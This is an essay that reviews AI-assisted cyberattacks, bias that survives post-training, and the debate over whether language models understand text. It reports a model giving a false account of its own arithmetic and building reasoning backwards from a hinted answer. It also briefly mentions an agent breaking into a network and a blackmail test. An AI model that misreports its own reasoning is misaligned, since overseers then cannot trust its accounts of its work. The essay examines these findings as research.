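Hospitals and utilities are often slow to patch their systems for good reasons. A hospital cannot switch off a scanner while patients are waiting, and it may need the manufacturer's approval before changing the software. A water company may have decades-old controllers for which no patches exist. Lack of money adds to the delay. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a British government news release, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses, and warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

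Advice to patch faster is therefore not enough for such organisations. CISA advises those that cannot patch promptly to consider disconnecting the vulnerable system or adding other protections. A hospital could keep an old scanner on a separate network that accepts connections only from the computers that need its images. The flaw would remain, but an agent searching the internet could not reach it directly. Separating the scanner also protects against flaws that have no patch yet. The exposure formula omits the time before a patch exists. If attackers find a flaw five days before the software maker publishes a patch, even an organisation that installs the patch in one day is exposed for six days.

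Patching also doesn't help with a default password or a key that an employee has accidentally published. The Swiss and American agencies therefore also recommend logins that need more than a password and accounts with the fewest permissions possible. Restricted permissions limit what an intruder can reach.

### Have attackers gained the upper hand?

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues thought AI might let far more people carry out cyberattacks, and doubted that new attack tools would always help defenders as much as attackers. They were right about the tools, as people with hostile aims had ARTEX within weeks of its release, and the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used it. The British agency does not say the frameworks can do more than a typical attacker, but they make existing methods quicker, cheaper and more thorough. In the campaigns documented so far, people still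 chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

The effect on the balance between attackers and defenders took longer to appear. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of patches, which might have suggested that defenders were ahead. Two months later the British and Swiss agencies both reported more AI-assisted attacks. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the traffic it sends and agencies now know to look for it. Nobody can say how much the risk to an average organisation has grown without counts of attempts as well as break-ins.

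The evidence supports a limited version of the forecast. Attackers have gained an advantage over organisations that leave known weaknesses open, because they can now find in minutes a mistake that might have gone unnoticed for years. They have not shown a similar advantage over organisations that patch quickly, restrict access and watch their networks. Chismon expects AI to favour attackers at least in the short term, until automated defence is reliable enough to use on live systems. The greater danger is that, before then, attackers will obtain a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra but without its safeguards. They could use it to look for new flaws in networks whose owners have already fixed the old ones.

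## Whether post-training removes bias learned from data

Bender and colleagues' warning that models would repeat the prejudices in web text predates the general post-training that chatbots now go through, partly to stop them from insulting people. A company can test a software patch by running the old exploit again, but checking whether training has removed a prejudice is harder because the prejudice may disappear from one kind of answer and remain in another.

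Overt bias is bias in what a model says about a group the user has named, such as calling disabled people a burden. Covert bias is bias in how it treats people whose names, dialect or circumstances only hint at the group, such as marking down an applicant who plays wheelchair basketball. A chatbot that praises disabled people may still mark down that applicant, and the praise makes the bias harder to notice.

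### Two early audits

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how often pretrained models produce unrequested abuse. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, cut each in half and had five models each continue the first half 25 times. An automatic scorer estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers counted any continuation scoring above 0.5 as toxic.

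GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the harmless openings. That figure describes the worst of 25 attempts. If every opening carried the same risk, a rate of just 2.7 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce it:

1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ ≈ 0.5

The same researchers showed that the training text was at least partly responsible. They trained one copy of GPT-2 a little further on non-toxic web pages and another on toxic ones. The share of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation fell from 48 to 23 per cent with the non-toxic pages and rose to 77 per cent with the toxic ones. Banning a list of offensive words lowered it only to 43 per cent. The toxicity scorer's ratings matched the researchers' own judgement on only about 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2, and scorers of this kind tend to overrate the toxicity of African American English.

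The second audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, the web data used to train Google's Switch-C. It compared C4 with a version that still contained the pages removed by the list of about 400 "bad" words, and used a classifier to estimate each page's dialect. The list had removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2 per cent of those in English associated with white Americans.

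Bender and colleagues had inferred that the list would also silence gay writers. Dodge and colleagues found that pages mentioning sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages mentioning any other identity group. In a sample of these removed pages, 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" and 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. They also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

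### What human feedback changed

Post-training reduces overt bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training praised the writer's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the post-trained ones did.

Covert bias was harder to remove from the models of that period. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers by their dialect. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, one tweet says of bad dreams that "they be feelin too real", which is translated as "they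 feel too real". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives that might come next.

They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, to see what the feedback had changed. They scored the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans, or with speakers of the dialect, using people's ratings of those words from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

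| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given text in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no human feedback | −0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5, human feedback | 1.05 | −1.03 |

The overt associations shifted from slightly negative to clearly positive, but the covert ones hardly changed. GPT-3.5's top words for African Americans included "brilliant" and "passionate", but its top words for the dialect's speakers included "lazy" and "dirty". The two models may differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison is only suggestive.

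Hofmann and colleagues also invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. Overall, the models they tested convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. In murder cases, the models chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the prejudice than of any harm to defendants.

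Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar gap using word associations. On a standard test of overt bias, which asks questions that the text does not settle, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information 98 per cent of the time. They then gave the model a shuffled list of words and two names, such as Julia and Ben, and told it to write one of the names after each word. If it gives Julia six of seven words about family and Ben five of seven words about work, the score is:

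6/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.57

A model whose answers were unrelated to the stereotype would average 0, and one whose answers matched it perfectly would score 1. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across eight post-trained models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared. The test statistics imply that the average score was about 0.4 standard deviations above zero.

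In a second test, the models made small decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. The bias was weaker, at about 0.2 standard deviations, but in the same direction, and the models refused only a fifth of the tasks. A weakness of the association test is that "black" and "white" have long had good and bad meanings unrelated to people, and the scores were lower when the researchers used African names instead.

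### A paired-prompt test, step by step

To measure covert bias in decisions, researchers often use pairs of prompts that differ in a single detail. A recruitment firm could test its screening model like this. It collects 1,000 job advertisements and writes a plausible CV for each. It makes two copies of every CV, one under a name common among white Americans and one under a name common among Black Americans. It sends each copy to the model in a separate conversation, so that neither answer can affect the other, and asks whether to invite the applicant to a first interview. The results might be:

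| The model's answers for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes to both | 560 |
| No to both | 380 |
| Yes only to the white-sounding name | 40 |
| Yes only to the Black-sounding name | 20 |

White-sounding names receive 600 invitations and Black-sounding ones 580, a gap of two percentage points. The 940 pairs with matching answers cannot reveal which group the model favours, so the analyst looks at the other 60 and asks how often chance would split them this unevenly. The usual method is McNemar's test:

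(|40 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (40 + 20) ≈ 6.0

If the two kinds of name were equally likely to win, a value this high would turn up in only about 1.4 per cent of such tests.

A gap of zero would not prove that names have no effect on the model's output. If the 60 pairs had split evenly, changing the name would still have changed the outcome 60 times. The firm could also compare two white-sounding names to find out how much of this effect is related to race.

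The firm also wouldn't learn how many people miss out on jobs, because a recruiter may overrule the model or may read only the applications it recommends. Real CVs also differ in schools, clubs and gaps in employment, which can reveal an applicant's group as surely as a name does. And if 20 employers use the same model, it may mark down the same applicant 20 times, whereas 20 human recruiters would have different prejudices.

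### Hiring models after 2023

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 models, with four pairs of CVs for each of 6,006 real job advertisements. They modelled the test on a field experiment in which large American companies contacted applicants with white-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was slightly more biased than those companies, favouring white-sounding names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

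Other researchers have found the same bias in favour of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by David Rozado in which nearly all of the 22 models tested preferred female candidates across 70 professions. It also cautions that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered wording in the job description.

These results contradict a simple version of the 2021 critique, in which a model trained on prejudiced text makes decisions with the same prejudice. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after post-training. They also point out that a preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment.

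The averages hide a good deal of arbitrariness. Changing the name altered the decision of the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or about 15 per cent, though the net advantage to Black-sounding names was only 3 percentage points. For Google's Gemma 4, changing the name altered about 2 per cent of decisions. An employer choosing between the two models would want to know how often the name changes the decision, as well as the average gap.

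### Fair to names, unfair to dialects

The same Llama model that favoured Black-sounding names rated African American English as less intelligent and less articulate. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested it and two other post-trained models, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits.

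They report the gaps as Cohen's *d*, calculated here as the average difference between the ratings of a tweet's two versions, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated each tweet alone, the standard version did better on nearly every trait. Most gaps were small or moderate, and the gap for being articulate was 0.59 to 0.69. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring because an employer with 100 applicants and five interview slots has to compare applicants, while Gao and colleagues had models judge them one at a time.

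Some of the gap may exist because crowd workers wrote the standard versions, and a tidied-up tweet can look more articulate than a casual one. Hofmann and colleagues had checked whether a general bias against non-standard text could explain their own results and concluded that it could not.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side gaps worse. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier finding that post-training reduces overt bias. But the results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as people, whereas a label on a tweet draws attention to its grammar. A model could have learned to describe a group favorably while remaining biased against the way its members talk.

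The researchers then tried to remove the bias from Llama by training it to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The gaps shrank for some traits and widened for others, and the improvement was least reliable in side-by-side comparisons. Similarly, when Anthropic trained on cases like those in its blackmail test, the test score improved but behaviour elsewhere did not.

Letting a model reason before it answers greatly reduces measured bias in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-association test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had previously shown consistent bias. Scores again run from −1 to 1.

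| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1; o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The stereotyped associations had therefore survived post-training in all four families. Reasoning cut Claude's score by more than two-thirds and left Llama's unchanged. The OpenAI comparison is the least certain because it involves two different models. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the unpleasant overtones of the word "cause", so it does not simply weaken every association a model has learned from word patterns. Perhaps some models, given time to reason, recognise a stereotype and apply what they learned about it in post-training. If so, they might do worse when the cue is harder to recognise, such as a turn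 of phrase in a covering letter.

An employer therefore cannot rely on a good result for names as evidence about dialect. It also cannot rely on a result from a model using reasoning if its own product turns reasoning off to save money. Gao and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Deciding such a case requires evidence about the tools and the people they screened, which no general audit of language models can provide.

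### Whose writing the filters remove

Newer kinds of filter have a bias similar to that of word lists. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English of white Americans. Two of the three exceptions were among the filters that used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, which is surprising because few of Wikipedia's contributors are from minorities.

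Filtering explains only part of the shortage. The dialect appears in about 0.07 per cent of the pages in C4, and restoring the pages that the word list removed would raise that to 0.11 per cent. About one American in eight is Black, and although many Black Americans do not speak the dialect, the gap is far too large to be explained by the word list. Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. People use the dialect mostly in conversation, and transcripts of conversation are scarce online.

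Even these counts are too high. Three native speakers trained in linguistics checked pages that the classifier had labelled as African American English and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The annotators thought 51 per cent of the filtered texts that did contain such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

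The filters also do some good. The word list removed many texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. The annotators still judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to be stereotyped, but this figure is rough because they hardly agreed on which ones.

Another audit suggests that filters do not always work against disadvantaged groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted mentions of well-known people in samples of web pages before and after applying seven filters. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. They conclude that filtering affects women most. But the quality filters they tested removed far more text and had the opposite effect. One, which favours pages similar to those linked on Reddit, removed 33 per cent of the mentions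 of Western women and 45 per cent of those of Western men. By a rough calculation from their figures, this filter raised women's share of all mentions from 21 to 25 per cent. The experiment covers only writing about famous people, so we cannot tell from it whether women's own writing fares as well.

Scarce data probably affects how models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an African American English one, even after text in African American English. In a multiple-choice version, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose standard English 60 per cent of the time, but Gemma 3 matched the dialect 63 per cent of the time, so the preference is not inevitable.

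Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred a chatbot that replied in standard English to one that imitated their dialect, so standard English replies may not bother them. It would harm them more if the model misunderstood them or silently "corrected" a witness statement it was supposed to transcribe. More data from speakers of the dialect could help, but the same researchers warn that collecting it without their consent would put their privacy at risk.

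### Models that learn from other models' text

A model's output usually contains less variety than the text it learned from. Take an expression that occurs once in 10,000 sentences, and suppose a developer trains the next model on nothing but 10,000 sentences written by the present one. The chance that the expression never appears is:

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the expression does not appear, the next model cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained the same way. Real training sets are much larger, so only much rarer expressions would disappear this way. Developers also keep human text in the training data. If half of the sentences still come from people, the expression stays at least half as common on average, and new human text can bring it back if one model fails to learn it.

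Minority speech is at particular risk because it is already rare. Of the C4 texts with features of African American English, 51 per cent did not seem to be by native speakers, and annotators thought 70 per cent of those were not written by humans. If they were right, machines wrote about 36 per cent of the texts with these features (0.51 × 0.70). C4 dates from 2019, before chatbots were common, but its largest single source was Google's patent site, where Dodge and colleagues found many pages that software had translated into English. If models also tend to continue dialect in standard English, the text they add to the web will make the dialect even rarer.

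This evidence concerns training data, and the effect on what current models say is less certain. Synthetic text can also be useful. Training on invented conversations about ethical dilemmas made Claude behave better, although Anthropic's researchers measured misbehaviour and not variety. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on human text and one on the same text with half of it replaced by model-written text, then compare the range of dialects and opinions in their answers. Outsiders cannot run a similar comparison on commercial models without knowing how much synthetic text each was trained on.

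### What developers disclose about their data

Developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the assessed companies' average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new questions and companies, such as Alibaba and xAI. But training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the same weakness in 2023 and 2024. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

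Developers document their filters as poorly as their data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports did not mention filtering out harmful content. Google's report on Gemma described its filters in a few general sentences. Developers briefly became more open after the criticism of 2021, and some released both filtered and unfiltered data, but openness then declined.

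Bender and colleagues worried that developers would not know what was in their data. A company today may have thorough records but keep them private, perhaps to avoid copyright claims or protect a commercial advantage. An index of public disclosures doesn't show whether a company is withholding its records or doesn't know what its data contains, and outside auditors can't see the records in either case. Gao and colleagues could measure that hiring bias had changed direction, but not whether new data, filters or post-training had caused the change.

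Training data can be published even on a large scale. The developers of OLMo, an openly documented model, published Dolma, a collection of 2.5 billion documents, and checked how their toxicity filter treated different dialects of English. Because Dolma is public, Deas and colleagues could count the African American English in it, which was about 0.12 per cent of its documents. They could not do the same for the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3.

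## Whether the critique depends on models lacking understanding

Some of the warnings about harm in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" don't depend on whether language models understand text. For example, an employer can measure whether a screening model ranks applicants with certain names higher without deciding whether it understands their CVs. But the phrase "stochastic parrot" is best known as the claim that a language model strings words together without reference to what they mean. Someone who thinks AI has since disproved that claim may dismiss the paper's warnings too, which would be reasonable only for the warnings that depend on it.

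### The octopus on the telegraph line

The claim comes from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* ("natural language understanding"), separate form from meaning. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning links form to something outside language, which in their account is what the speaker wants to get across. They define it as a set of pairs:

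M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i, and understanding e means recovering i. Knowing the dictionary meanings of the words helps but may not be enough. For example, someone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a "China trip" is a guest who has recently been to China. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn M, however much text it gets.

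Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by undersea telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent after messages about ropes and nails. Later, a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. A had made sense of the earlier replies only by assuming that B was there and meant something by them.

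When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" It also failed in five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, with answers that included seven, six, ten and five. They argued, wrongly, that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-3, which was such a model, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples.

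The mistake shows a gap in the argument. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning so that text alone cannot supply it, then predicts that a system without meaning will eventually make errors that reveal the lack. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the first step under some definitions of meaning, but points out that this step implies nothing about how well a model will do at tasks carried out entirely in language. Bender and Koller connect the two steps by arguing that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But a system can lack understanding and still not rely on memorising, as a pocket calculator does when it applies a rule to do far more sums than anyone could list.

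### What a reader can learn from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition itself. People know what a postage stamp is without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of glass or a scent mark used by intelligent ants. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in how it relates to paying, letters and delivery. Text contains evidence of those relations because people who have the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements are evidence of gravity. The octopus would lack part of the meaning of "coconut", including what one looks like, but could have other parts.

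The disagreement is partly about what "meaning" should cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the parrot argument works only if meaning consists of reference to the world and speakers' intentions. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the answer changes if meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly how a word presents the thing it refers to.

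Bender and Koller's side has mathematical support too. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how much of a speaker's intended meaning anyone can recover from the words alone. They split the uncertainty that remains after hearing an utterance into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

In their notation, M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. Suppose four regulars at a café order "the usual" equally often, and each means a different drink. The words alone leave four equally likely drinks, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. A barista who recognises the customer knows which drink is meant, so the context removes both bits. Without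 that context, nobody can guess right more than a quarter of the time, no matter how much they have read.

A person who saw the order only on a slip of paper would face the same limit. The limit also concerns what someone meant on one occasion, so it doesn't settle how much a model can learn about coffee. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so a chatbot with the customer's previous orders in its input has some of the information the barista has.

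A small experiment bears on another of the 2020 predictions, that a model trained on Java programs but never shown one running could not learn what programs do. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model to predict the text of programs that steer through a grid. Each program came after some examples of the grid at the start and the finish. The text never included the positions in between, but a separate classifier could read them from the model's internal activity with increasing accuracy as training went on. The researchers used a control to check that the classifier had not worked out the positions by itself.

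Bender and Koller had already accepted that example inputs and outputs give a partial link to meaning, but they thought a developer would have to build in a way for the model to recognise and interpret them. Jin and Rinard's model had no such addition and learned by ordinary next-token prediction.

### Inside a working model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, but the researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated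 ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin in the model.

Another test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they studied.

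These interventions matter because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns, a researcher may read information from a model's internal activity that the model never uses. Changing the Texas features changed the answer, so the model was using them. But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successes. The tools have since improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language.

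The experiments contradict the idea that a model only stitches word sequences together. They don't settle whether the model understands in Bender and Koller's sense, because a Texas feature could be linked to features for Austin and Dallas without being linked to the actual place. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three levels of understanding instead of a yes-or-no test. At the first level, a model connects the many appearances of one thing into a concept. At the second, it connects concepts through facts about the world, and at the third, it replaces memorised facts with a compact rule that covers them. The Dallas result is evidence of the second level, and GPT-3's additions may be evidence of the third.

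### Training on more than text

The 2020 argument, as stated, also does not cover today's leading models. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from photographs paired with text, or from records of whether a listener had understood. Developers now train models on images, reward answers that people prefer, and let agents run programs and see the results.

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer sympathetic to the 2021 paper, is more skeptical of tools, observing that a chatbot which looks up a train's position receives only more text (Salvaggio, 2026). That point is fair for lookups, but running a program is different. Bender and Koller define a program's meaning as the way it turns inputs into outputs, and an agent that runs a program receives that information.

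The 2021 paper says that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds this the paper's hardest claim to accept, because companies use human feedback to fit the text to an imagined reader.

### Proofs that nobody had written

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

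In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

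Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This is now plainly wrong as a limit on what these systems can do. A defender could count finding a new proof as manipulating form, since a proof is a string of symbols that a computer checks by applying rules to their form. The claim would then no longer rule out anything a reader in 2021 would have expected it to.

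The mathematical results do not refute the narrower argument of 2020, because the models that produced them were trained on far more than text prediction. GPT-3's arithmetic and Jin and Rinard's experiment are better evidence about models trained on prediction alone. But hardly anyone sells such models, so the narrower argument is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a current product.

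### Bender's answers in 2026

In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a May 2026 post, Bender replies to people who think progress in AI has disproved the phrase "stochastic parrot". She answers that the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis that could be disproved, and that she is criticizing what people do.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes a language model as combining sequences "it has observed in its vast training data", "haphazardly" and by probability, without reference to meaning. This description is only partly accurate. Models do use probability, and they do combine words and short phrases that appeared in their training data. But a proof that nobody had found before cannot be a patchwork of existing proofs in any interesting sense, and the evidence that models plan rhymes in advance counts against "haphazardly".

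Only the critique's claim about meaning can be made unfalsifiable, by assuming from the start that text has meaning only if its producer has communicative intents and that no program can have them. Because these assumptions are consistent with any result, a clinic cannot use them to predict how often the letters will be wrong.

*Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related complaint that critics who lose the argument about one claim behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" can move to another without saying so. It separates seven such claims, including that models merely chain words together, that they cannot reason and that nobody can hold them to account. The post too readily treats the 2021 paper as describing a simple word-chaining program. A commenter points out that the paper distinguishes transformers from those older models.

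Bender's co-author Margaret Mitchell narrows the phrase in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), explaining that it was meant to name the logical mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language. GPT-2's fluent nonsense about the bear shows that this is a mistake. But the case for current models' abilities doesn't depend on that inference, because it rests on checked proofs and working programs. Salvaggio goes further in Cybernetic Forests' *On flocks* and moves away from the parrot image for agents.

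The second half of Bender's answer, about what people do, holds up better. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe what people build systems to do and to assign agency to people. A reporter following this advice would write that Israeli police arrested a man after trusting a mistranslation, not that an AI got him arrested. The first version assigns responsibility to the police and is true whatever goes on inside the translation software.

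The advice works less well when investigators need to know why an agent broke into a real network. The operators are responsible, but preventing a repeat requires knowing what in the model led to the break-in. Lindsey reports that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can study that without holding the model responsible.

### Which harms need the premise

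To sort the harms, imagine a model that understands everything it reads, and ask whether each one would remain.

| Harm or risk in the 2021 paper | Needs models to lack understanding? | Likely effect of greater ability |
|---|---|---|
| Bias inherited from training data | No | Could go either way |
| Leaked personal data | No | Could go either way |
| Mass-produced extremist text | No | Worse, because the text is more convincing |
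| No accountable author | No | Worse, because people delegate more |
| Research effort wasted on a dead end | Yes | Largely disappears |
| Readers see meaning where there is none | Yes | The claim weakens, but misplaced trust may grow |

Human recruiters understand CVs and may still prefer some names to others. A more capable model may be better at recognising a stereotype and setting it aside, as some models did when they could reason first, but it may also be better at guessing an applicant's background from faint clues.

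Personal data is similar. A model that recognised a telephone number as private could decline to repeat it. But a capable agent could combine an old newsletter, a photograph and a property record to find out where someone lives, even if it leaked nothing from its training data.

Accountability depends on institutions. A surgeon who makes a serious mistake can lose their licence, and the patient can sue. A model that understood surgery equally well would have no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, so the patient would still need a person or company to answer for the mistake. As models improve, people will hand more decisions over to them, and patients will more often find that no particular person made the decision.

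Two items in the table do depend on the premise that models lack understanding. Bender and colleagues warned that chasing benchmark scores with ever larger models could draw resources away from real progress in language understanding. This worry was reasonable if such models could not lead to that progress, but their results in mathematics and programming make that view very hard to defend. The environmental impact of the computing, the paper's first concern, does not depend on the premise.

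The other is the claim that readers are under an illusion when they find meaning in a model's text. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the text has at least some meaning and there may be no illusion. But a narrower version of the claim survives, because readers can still be wrong about how a model arrived at its answer. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one, which was false. On a harder problem, when the researchers supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to produce steps that led to it.

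Greater ability makes it more reasonable to trust a model's answers, but it can also lead people to rely on them more. Suppose a reader asks an older model 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong answers, 60 of which are clumsy enough to notice, leaving 40 false beliefs. A better model gives only 10 wrong answers to the same questions, but they are so plausible that the reader notices just one, leaving 9 false beliefs. If the reader is impressed and starts asking five times as many questions, the total rises to 45, which is more than with the older model.
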